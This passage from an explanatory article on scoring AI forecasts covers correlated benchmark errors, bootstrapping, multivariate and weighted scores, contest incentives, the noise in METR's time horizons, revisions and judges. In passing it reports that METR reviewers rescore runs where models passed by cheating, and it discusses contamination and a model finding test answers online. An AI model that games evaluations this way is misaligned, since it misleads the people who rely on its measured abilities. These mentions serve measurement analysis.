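The method also worked on new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it on 27, using only data from before each model's release plus five of that model's own scores, and the typical error was 4.8 points. They cite an earlier study of 591 models on 12 benchmarks in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance. The scores in their own data come from companies and outside testers who used different settings, and changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

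These are correlations between the scores of different models, whereas a scorer needs the correlation between forecast errors. A forecaster who correctly predicts how strong the best model will be is left with errors of only a few points, which could be nearly independent across benchmarks. But forecasters are mainly uncertain about the strength of future models, and if two numbers largely determine a model's scores, a wrong guess about those numbers affects every benchmark. A survey of 20 benchmarks for the same date could then contain little more than two independent errors.

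Spreading questions over time helps more than adding benchmarks. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years, four questions a year for five years are worth 5 × 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent outcomes, compared with 1.9 for 20 questions in one year. Paleka and colleagues recommend separate periods for this reason, and add that the forecast date has to change as well as the outcome date. Otherwise a single event, such as an election, can influence every period. Errors in AI forecasts may still be correlated between years, since forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress one year may do so again the next.

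### Hours and months in the energy data

Energy data have the same problem in a milder form, because forecast errors in neighbouring hours are related. Suppose that hits and misses have a correlation of 0.98 between consecutive hours, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. The effective sample size of a long series of n hours is then about n × (1 − 0.98)/(1 + 0.98), so a year of hourly outcomes is equivalent to about 88 independent ones. This raises the standard error of the measured coverage of a 90% interval from 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points, if the true coverage is 90%.

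Messner and colleagues show that a short run of hours can be misleading. They compared two models on 6,789 test hours from an Australian wind farm, one fitted with absolute error and the other with squared error. Over all the test hours, the model fitted with absolute error had the lower mean absolute error, as expected (13.54% of capacity against 14.27%). Over the first 200 hours, or about eight days, it had the higher one (13.97% against 12.93%).

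Even a ranking based on three months of forecasts can reverse when a fourth is added. From September to November 2011, Haben and Giasemidis's hybrid method had a slightly lower average loss than their temperature-based method (5.36 versus 5.42), but with December included its average loss was higher (6.41 versus 6.09).

For these reasons, the twelve monthly tasks are a better unit than the hours. They are much closer to independent, though not fully so, since a cold December upset most teams' January forecasts. The nearest equivalent of a month in AI forecasting is a survey round.

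### Is one forecaster really better than another?

Bootstrapping estimates how much of one forecaster's lead over another could be luck. The scorer takes the N differences between the two forecasters' losses, draws N of them at random with replacement, and averages the draw. After thousands of repeats, the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the lead is. Messner and colleagues warn that this method understates the uncertainty when successive errors are related. The usual fix is to draw whole blocks, such as months, so that related hours stay together.

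The choice of block can change the conclusion. Suppose that forecaster A's loss is 1 point lower than B's in eight months of a year and 1.5 points higher in the other four. As an extreme case, suppose also that the difference is constant within each month. A leads by 0.17 points on average. Drawing single hours gives a standard error of 0.013, so A's lead looks conclusive at 13 standard errors. Drawing whole months gives a standard error of 0.34, which is twice A's lead.

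Resampling whole blocks doesn't help when there are hardly any blocks. Three survey rounds drawn with replacement can produce only ten different combinations, which give little information about what the results of a fourth round might be.

The Diebold-Mariano test allows for related errors with a formula instead of resampling. With d as the average difference between the two forecasters' scores, the test statistic is

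DM = d / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/N]

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If the differences are positively related, the extra terms make the denominator larger, so the same lead gives a smaller statistic. If the forecasters are equally good and the series is long, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 one time in twenty.

Messner and colleagues applied the test to the squared errors of their wind models. The models fitted with squared and absolute error were indistinguishable (p = 0.98), but the model fitted with pinball loss at level 0.3 was clearly worse by this measure (p ≈ 10⁻⁸).

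*Forecaster's Dilemma* explains why the sum often stops at lag h − 1 for forecasts made h steps ahead. Ideal forecasts have related errors only when the periods they cover overlap. A monthly survey that asks about AI capabilities three years ahead has h = 36, so the scorer would need to estimate 35 covariances, which would take decades of surveys.

The test isn't usable with five one-off questions, and even a simple count of wins can show little. If two forecasters are equally good and the questions are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) that one or the other will win all five, so even a clean sweep doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. A sweep by luck is more likely if one forecaster always expects faster progress than the other, because that forecaster could win all five questions as a result of a single year of fast progress.

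### Scoring forecasts jointly

Separate quantiles for each benchmark can't express the belief that results will be unexpectedly high or low together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% quantile for each of five benchmarks. The chance that all five results exceed their quantiles is 1 in 100,000 if the results are independent and 1 in 10 if they always move together. Both beliefs produce the same quantiles, so they always receive the same pinball losses. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out that forecasts that differ only in how the quantities depend on one another need a score calculated from several quantities at once.

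To give a joint forecast, the forecaster supplies scenarios, each with a value for every benchmark. The energy score extends the CRPS formula for simulated outcomes from one quantity to several:

Energy score = average distance from a scenario to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two scenarios

The distance is the straight-line distance, with one dimension for each benchmark. The variogram score looks only at the gaps between benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks i and j, it compares the actual gap with the average gap in the scenarios:

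Variogram score = Σ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|^p)²

The power p is usually 0.5. For example, two benchmarks might each have even odds of a best score of 40 or 80. One forecaster expects both scores to be 40 or both to be 80. A second thinks the scores are independent, so all four combinations are equally likely. A third also links the two, but expects both to be 0 or both to be 40. The best score turns out to be 80 on both benchmarks.

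| Forecast | CRPS on each benchmark | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, 40 or 80 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Independent, 40 or 80 | 10 | 17.1 | 10 |
| Linked, 0 or 40 | 50 | 70.7 | 0 |

CRPS can't distinguish the first two forecasters, but both joint scores can. However, the variogram score gives the third forecaster a perfect result, because lowering every benchmark forecast by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) therefore classes it as proper but not strictly proper, while the energy score is strictly proper. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) recommends using several scores together, since the variogram score can't detect an error shared by all quantities. This is a serious weakness for AI, where forecasters have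 made this kind of error most often.

The energy score also has a weakness. According to Allen and colleagues, several studies found that it responds mainly to the forecasts of the separate quantities. In one test in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), a wrong correlation changed the variogram score by about 25%. Two researchers had earlier concluded from the same test that the energy score is poor at detecting such errors. The table shows a clear difference only because it compares perfect dependence with no dependence.

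An AI survey could avoid scenarios by asking about a combined quantity, such as how many of ten thresholds models will reach by the end of the year. The answer is one number, so ordinary pinball loss applies. A forecaster who expects the thresholds to be reached or missed together gives a wider range than one who expects independent results. Messner and colleagues suggest the same approach for the total wind power of a region. Neither scenarios nor combined quantities create more data, since one year still provides only one joint outcome.

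### Rare events

Pinball loss gives forecasters little reason to get extreme quantiles right. Suppose a benchmark score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The true 99% quantile is 23.3 points above the median, but the forecaster reports 16.4, which is really the 95% quantile. The score is five times as likely to exceed the reported value as the forecast implies, yet the expected loss at the 99% level rises by just 0.11 points. The same 6.8-point error in the median adds 0.89. Coverage also reveals the error slowly, because it takes 59 independent outcomes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one above the reported quantile.

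The Brier score has a similar bias. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and answers 50% to the rest, for an average score of 0.125. Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, although the first would be far more useful to someone preparing for a disaster.

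Judging forecasters on the dramatic outcomes alone creates the forecaster's dilemma, in which an honest forecaster looks worse than one who exaggerates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* simulates this with outcomes that are each the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know, with variance 1/3, and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster uses the known part correctly, another ignores it, and an "extremist" uses it but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows average scores over 10,000 outcomes, and lower is better.

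| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | CRPS weighted towards high values, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the known part | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst record overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Most very high outcomes are high partly because of noise, which nobody could have foreseen. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's median is on average 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The effect disappears when noise is small, so exaggeration most improves a forecaster's record on the highest outcomes in fields where prediction is hardest.

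The last column of the table shows the remedy, which is to score every outcome, including the ordinary ones, with the threshold-weighted CRPS, here counting only thresholds above 1.64. This penalizes an extremist for each false alarm. But the weighting doesn't make a few extremes more informative. In the simulated Diebold-Mariano tests in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, weighted scores generally identified the better forecast no more often than unweighted ones.

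Sorting results by outcome is misleading even without an extremist. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* shows that it makes calibrated forecasts look biased, as happens to the perfect forecaster in this example.

AI forecasting is exposed to the same bias. A record score can show well before 2030 that a forecast for that year was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until 2030. A list of misses compiled in 2026 will therefore contain too many underestimates, and people who always predict dramatic progress will look better than they should. This bias can't explain the misses on questions whose date has passed, such as those about 2025 benchmark results.

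### Prizes for first place

Ranking forecasters gives them another reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

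The best distortion is sometimes a slight shift rather than an extreme forecast. Suppose three people forecast a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all three honestly say 0.5 and ties are split at random, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one of them says 0.499 instead, that person wins almost half the time.

Real contestants do this. The winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest told Kaggle that he modelled his rivals' likely entries and chose the submission most likely to win a prize.

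Adding questions doesn't remove the incentive if the questions are related. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden fair coin decides whether the other coins in a long series land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A calibrated forecaster says 50% for every flip, while one gambler always says 67% and another always says 33%. The gambler who guessed the hidden coin correctly gets an average log score of −0.64 per flip, the calibrated forecaster gets −0.69, and the other gambler gets −0.87 (higher is better). In a long series the calibrated forecaster almost never comes first, although each gambler's expected score is worse. For AI benchmarks, the hidden coin might be whether progress speeds up or slows down that year.

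Repeating the contest with a new hidden coin each time makes a lucky win less likely. A gambler has to guess right in more than three-quarters of the contests to beat the calibrated forecaster's total. The chance of that is 50% with one contest, 19% with five and 5% with ten. But with enough gamblers, one of them will probably still win.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

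1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

For several questions, the organiser averages these chances. A forecaster's report can change only their own score in the formula, so they do best by maximising their expected score, which means reporting honestly. Suppose the two forecasters from the first example are scored by 1 minus the squared error. The one who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. The same argument works for quantiles if the possible outcomes have a fixed range, as benchmark percentages do, because the scorer can rescale pinball loss to lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't work for the log score, which has no limit.

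The lottery still gives forecasters a reason to be honest when questions are related, but skill has very little effect on who wins. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, this almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. However, both that result and the incentive to be honest in this version depend on the questions being independent. Witkowski and colleagues show that if every question is a copy of the first, no contest can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions it has.

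With only one year of related benchmarks, organisers of AI contests therefore can't both encourage honest forecasts and reliably identify the best forecaster. Paying every forecaster according to their score would avoid the problem, but the contest would lose the publicity that a large prize brings.

### From next year to the next decade

The forecasts people care about most, such as when AI will be able to do most human work, may take decades to score. It would help if accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmark results showed whose long-term forecasts to trust.

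Witkowski and colleagues call it well established that forecasters who did well on past events tend to do well on later ones. If someone's forecasts for 2025 were too low because they misjudged the trend, their date for a 2030 milestone is probably too late for the same reason. But Paleka and colleagues, citing research on financial markets, warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check this.

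In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had a near-zero correlation with estimates of existential risk. Accurate forecasters didn't tend to give either high or low estimates, and nobody yet knows which estimates were right. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years when the next set of questions resolves in 2030.

A harder problem is that people with very different long-term views often agree about the near future. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public gave median forecasts for the year-end time horizon that were within half an hour of each other, but their median dates for reaching an 8-hour horizon were up to nine years apart. The 2026 result can do little to separate year-end forecasts that are so close.

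The number of questions needed depends on how far the two views differ on each. Suppose one view gives every question a 40% chance of "yes" and the other gives 30%. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 4/3, and each "no" multiplies them by 6/7. If the first view is right, it takes about 130 independent questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the two chances are instead 80% and 20%, about four questions are enough.

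Some questions are informative only if the less likely answer comes up. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a "no" would raise the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only 9%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Organisers would learn most from milestones on which the long-term camps already disagree, so they should ask each camp for its forecasts before choosing the questions.

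## What if the capability is measured imperfectly?

Every scoring method so far assumes that the scorer knows the outcome exactly. This is nearly true for electricity load, because trying harder to measure it would not have produced a higher reading from the same customers. But a published AI score depends on the testers as well as the model.

According to METR's account of its time-horizon tests, staff first choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and limit the time and amount of text each run can use. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating, and rescore them. A different scaffold, higher limits or a stricter reviewer could give the same model a different time horizon.

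### Why the best public score is often a lower bound

A weak scaffold or a small budget makes a model fail tasks that it could otherwise do. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites research showing that scores at a fixed budget can understate models' abilities or change their ranking. Published scores also leave out untested models. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and after an update in May 2026 the list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes results only for public models, so models that companies keep private are missing too. A best published score of 60% therefore often means only that some model can score at least 60%.

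Imperfect measurement matters when forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, because a published score is only evidence of that. It doesn't matter when they predict the published score itself, such as the highest score on a named leaderboard on 31 December.

Other errors push scores up, such as contamination, where a model has seen test questions or answers in training. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) checked for this by leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is just unusually good at a handful of public tasks about optimising code and models.

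Taking the highest of several results also favours lucky ones, as it did on the 2012 energy competition's leaderboard. If five equally good models are measured with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest result will be 3.5 points too high on average.

### The August 2026 audit

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, concluded that the data couldn't support the planned model, and audited the data instead. Costa used the public record as it stood on 12 August 2026 and entered each model release, test result, correction and benchmark revision as a dated event with a source. The audit covers 144 events, 12 benchmark versions and 62 models, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Costa chose models that were important or that the planned forecast needed, so the percentages describe this sample, not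 the whole field.

The planned forecast would have predicted capability from the computing power used in training, but only seven of the 62 models had both a compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, had no compute estimate, and no open-weight model had a METR horizon. The lack of horizons for open-weight models seems partly due to Costa's method. METR's update log includes open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but Costa used only readings from version 1.1 of METR's task set, and METR probably didn't remeasure these models on it.

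One organisation, METR, supplied 52 of the 71 events that reported a quantity, or 73%. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if it came equally from 1.85 sources. Costa seems to have counted each model's 50% and 80% horizons separately, since 52 is exactly twice the number of models with METR results (26). Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Either way, an error in METR's tasks would affect most of the evidence.

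Costa also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the same test, using seven models that METR had measured with both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, so two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 16 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 28 on the new one. The 95% interval for this slope, 1.02 to 1.39, is wide because there were few models. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

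Costa recommends retesting a fixed set of models whenever a benchmark changes, and having several laboratories repeat the measurements. Anyone who publishes a dated forecast should also report six things:

1. what exactly the forecast is about
2. the benchmark, its version, and how its scores relate to those of other versions
3. the model, scaffold, tools, judge and budget
4. the data that support the trend, and how the forecaster handled missing data
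5. how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has replicated them
6. a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method on past data with proper scoring rules or interval coverage

Forecasters could supply the first three today. The fourth and fifth depend largely on data that AI companies and testers would have to publish.

### How precise are METR's time horizons?

METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR stresses that readers should take such error bars literally. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of about 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which here means randomly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time.

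The intervals widen when models fail too few of the tasks. METR needs tasks both easier and harder than the point at which a model succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May models were again near the top of its range.

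The intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR's March note estimates the effect of several choices on the horizons of recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower (possibly 0–60%) | About 20% higher (possibly 0–50%) |

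Errors in task lengths are large because people work at different speeds. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR's staff estimated the length instead, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

The choice of curve can make a better model look worse. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and without them the curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. METR found that most reasonable alternatives give estimates inside its published intervals, but this is mainly because the intervals are so wide.

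METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers models' abilities in AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts the length of tasks recent models can complete, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week of human time, doubling about every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer tasks, but the human times for most of them are estimated, which is the less reliable of METR's two methods.

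Growth rates in METR's time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels out when a scorer divides one horizon by another. It is therefore safer to ask by what factor the record will grow in a year than how many hours it will reach, as long as METR uses the same tasks to measure the horizons at the start and end of the year. METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would cause an error that doesn't cancel out and that ErnestScribbler couldn't test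 for.

### Why noise makes good forecasts look overconfident

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is its average over unlimited runs. A forecaster correctly believes that the true score follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 4. The published score comes from one run, which adds an independent error with standard deviation 3, so the published score has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The table compares a correct forecast of the true score with a correct forecast of the published score.

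| Forecast | 80% interval | Coverage of true scores | Coverage of published scores | CRPS against true scores | CRPS against published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score (standard deviation 4) | 54.9 to 65.1 | 80% | 69% | 2.26 | 2.85 |
| Published score (standard deviation 5) | 53.6 to 66.4 | 89% | 80% | 2.29 | 2.82 |

Someone who checks coverage against published scores will conclude that the first forecaster is overconfident, even though their forecast of the true score is perfect. For the same reason, the second forecaster has a better CRPS, but by only 1%. Noise therefore distorts a coverage check far more than a comparison of average scores.

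The statistician Christopher Ferro described this problem in 2017. A proper score rewards the best forecast of whatever the scorer observes, which is a noisy measurement and not the truth. Ferro's remedy is to adjust the score so that its average equals the one that perfect measurements would have given. With squared error this is easy, because independent noise adds its own variance to everyone's average, and the scorer can subtract it. Ferro also corrected the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only a forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ. With s as the standard deviation of the noise, the corrected penalty is

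[(y − μ)² − s²] / σ² + ln σ²

Without the s² term, the forecast of the true score in the table has an average penalty of 4.34 and the forecast of the published score has 4.22, so the forecast of the published score ranks first. Including the term changes the averages to 3.77 and 3.86, which puts the forecast of the true score first.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. If the scorer thinks that s is 4 when it is really 3, the best standard deviation to report is 3 instead of 4, so the corrected score rewards overconfidence. In 2021, Julie Bessac and Philippe Naveau instead averaged the score over the true values that could have produced a measurement. In this example, a published score of 70 implies a true score of about 66.4, give or take 2.4, because unusually high readings are partly luck. That calculation needs a distribution for true scores before the test, and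 AI forecasters disagree about that distribution.

METR's measurements are noisy enough to affect interval coverage. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). On a logarithmic scale, that 60% interval implies a standard deviation of a factor of 1.8. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies measurement error of about a factor of 1.9. If Cotra's range were a calibrated forecast of the true horizon, measurements this noisy would fall inside it only 43% of the time. The range would have to run from about 12 to 50 hours to contain 60% of them.

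These figures are rough because METR's interval extends further above the estimate than below it. Much of the error also comes from the choice of tasks. This error affects every model together, so averaging over several models wouldn't remove it.

By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement alone doesn't prove this, since its interval contains Cotra's whole forecast range. The stronger evidence was that ten months of progress were still to come.

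### When the outcome is only known to be between 60 and 70

Sometimes a scorer knows only a range for the outcome. Two testers might report 60 and 70 for the same model, with no way to tell which is closer to the true value. The scorer can still calculate each forecaster's mean pinball loss for every outcome in that range. Ada's quantiles below are those from the first pinball loss example.

| Forecaster | Quantiles at 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 | Loss at 60 | Loss at 70 | Range of losses |
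|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20, 35, 45, 60, 80 | 3.35 | 6.35 | 3.35 to 6.35 |
| Ben | 40, 52, 62, 70, 85 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 1.35 to 2.15 |
| Cleo | 50, 60, 66, 72, 80 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.90 to 1.50 |
| Dan | 55, 64, 70, 76, 85 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 2.70 |

The highest loss is always at one end of the range, but the lowest can be in between. Ben's loss is lowest at 62, the median he forecast.

Ben beats Ada whatever the outcome was, because his highest possible loss is below her lowest. Cleo also beats Ben whatever the outcome was, even though their ranges of possible loss overlap. Both losses depend on the same unknown outcome, so the scorer should compare them at each possible value, and Cleo's is lower everywhere from 60 to 70. Ben and Dan can't be ranked, because Ben's loss is lower if the outcome was below about 63.9 and Dan's is lower if it was above.

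To check whether a ranking holds across the range of possible outcomes, the scorer needs to compare losses only at the two ends of the range and at any forecast quantile inside it, because the difference between two forecasters' losses follows a straight line between neighbouring quantiles. If one forecaster is ahead at all of those points, the ranking holds. At quantile levels where both forecasts are on the same side of the range, the difference in loss is the same for every outcome in the range. For example, medians of 45 and 50 differ by 2.5 points of loss at every outcome from 60 to 70. Uncertainty about the outcome therefore matters most when the forecasts are close to it.

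A measurement ceiling needs different treatment. METR's old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a scorer could replace every forecast and reading above 16 with 16, just as clipping replaces dates after the scoring date with that date. Cotra's quantiles would become 15, 16 and 16. For any result of 16 hours or more, the only loss would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 hours, from the 15-hour quantile. As with dates, clipping gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but the score ignores the part of the forecast above 16 hours, which matters most here.

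This works only because the ceiling depends on the tasks and not on the result. Suppose instead that the scorer treats the best published score, say 60, as a lower bound and does not penalize forecasts above it. Then someone who forecasts 100 for every quantile always has a loss of zero.

### Revised benchmarks and mistaken rulings

METR corrected a modelling mistake on 3 March 2026. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a 10-hour estimate could fall to 8 hours. The answer to whether any model had passed 9 hours by the end of February could therefore have changed after the correction.

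Contest rules need to state in advance whether forecasts will be scored against the first published figure or the corrected one. The corrected figure is usually closer to the truth, so it better shows who understands AI progress. Using the first figure lets organizers pay prizes promptly, but forecasters should then allow for the errors it may contain. In either case, someone should save a copy of the first figure. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures.

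METR obtained the November reading with tasks that it introduced after Cotra made the forecast. If a working week is 40 hours, the reading matches the forecast's quantile at level 0.8. The pinball losses would be 5 hours at level 0.2, 8 at the median and zero at 0.8, an average of 4.3. Because the tasks changed, a careful scorer would report the loss as provisional and, if METR can measure enough models on both sets of tasks, convert the reading to the old scale with a range of uncertainty.

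Wrong rulings on yes-or-no questions affect confident forecasters most. Suppose 5% of rulings are wrong, at random and in either direction. A forecaster who is 99% sure an event will happen should expect a ruling of "yes" with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1%, and does best by reporting that. Even a forecaster who is certain shouldn't report more than 95%. So forecasters may avoid extreme probabilities because they doubt the judge, even when they are confident about the event.

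### Questions settled by a panel's opinion

No benchmark can establish whether artificial general intelligence exists, so the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 question depends on whether a majority of its own panel, LEAP, agrees that it does. To count, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile employee, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was that a majority would agree by 2050.

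Forecasters answering this question have to predict the panelists' opinions as well as the technology. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that such a system will exist by 2040. If it does, they think there is a 60% chance that most panelists will agree that it exists, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance that most will wrongly say it does. Their forecast for the question should be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%. A reader who took 49% as their probability that the system will exist would be 31 percentage points too low.

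The institute made a mistake of this kind itself. One of the first LEAP surveys described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute's report first presented this forecast share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

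Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. That expert would then be certain that it would not come first, because the leading one of three scenarios must have at least a third of the votes. The institute accepted the objection and rewrote the result as a prediction about what panelists would say.

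The question's wording also determines how an answer is scored. If 60% of panelists choose the rapid scenario in 2030, an answer of 23% is 37 percentage points too low, and its pinball loss at level 0.5 is 18.5 points. If the answer were misread as the probability that the rapid scenario would win the vote, its squared error would be (0.23 − 1)² = 0.59.

### Should judges decide?

The best argument for judges is that precise tests may measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks are different and messier than METR's, so these ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. But a forecaster could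 predict METR's number perfectly and still be wrong about how useful AI is at work.

METR has also begun to use human judgement. For its November update, it asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research. Members of its staff scored the designs, a judgement no automatic marking scheme could have made. According to Faisal, none was good enough to use, though Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar".

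Judges can also go by a question's purpose when its wording would give the wrong result. If a model passes a test because it found the answers online, a judge can rule that it hasn't reached the milestone, whereas the milestone would count as reached under a rule based only on the score.

One problem with using judges is that they may have a stake in the result. LEAP's panelists receive prizes for accuracy, and on the panel's own questions they will help decide which forecasts were accurate. One vote among hundreds rarely changes the result, but people who have publicly predicted slow progress may sincerely find it harder to see fast progress. The panel's membership will also change. The institute planned its surveys to run through 2028, so it would have to reconvene or replace the panel for a vote in December 2030 or in the 2090s. What people mean by "outperform" may also shift as they get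 used to AI.

Under a majority rule, a small change in panelists' opinions can greatly change a forecast's score. If 49% of panelists agree that general intelligence exists, a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.64, but if 51% agree, the error is 0.04. Forecasting the share of panelists who agree avoids this jump, because a two-point change in the share changes the pinball loss at level 0.5 by at most one point.

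Judgement is worth using where no test captures the milestone, but the forecasters should not be the judges. Organisers could name the judges in advance, give them written criteria and the same evidence, and publish every vote. They could also have two separate groups of judges rule on the same sample of questions. If the groups make mistakes independently and at the same rate, disagreement on 10% of the questions would imply that each group is wrong on about 5%. Scorers need this error rate to correct for mistaken rulings.

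## How can scores on different milestones be compared?

Pinball loss has the same unit as the outcome, so losses on different milestones may be in percentage points, hours or years, and their total depends on the choice of units. Suppose Greta's losses are 5 percentage points on a benchmark and 4 hours on a time horizon, while Hugo's are 8 percentage points and 2 hours. Greta has the lower total, 9 against 10. If the time horizon is in minutes instead, Hugo has the lower total, 128 against 245.

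A scorer can make scores on different milestones easier to compare by dividing each loss by a baseline's loss, standardising losses across forecasters, comparing ranks, or changing the scale before scoring.

### Dividing by a baseline's loss

The 2014 energy competition rated teams by their percentage gain over a baseline. Forecasters usually call this a skill score:

Skill score = 100 × (1 − forecaster's loss / baseline's loss)

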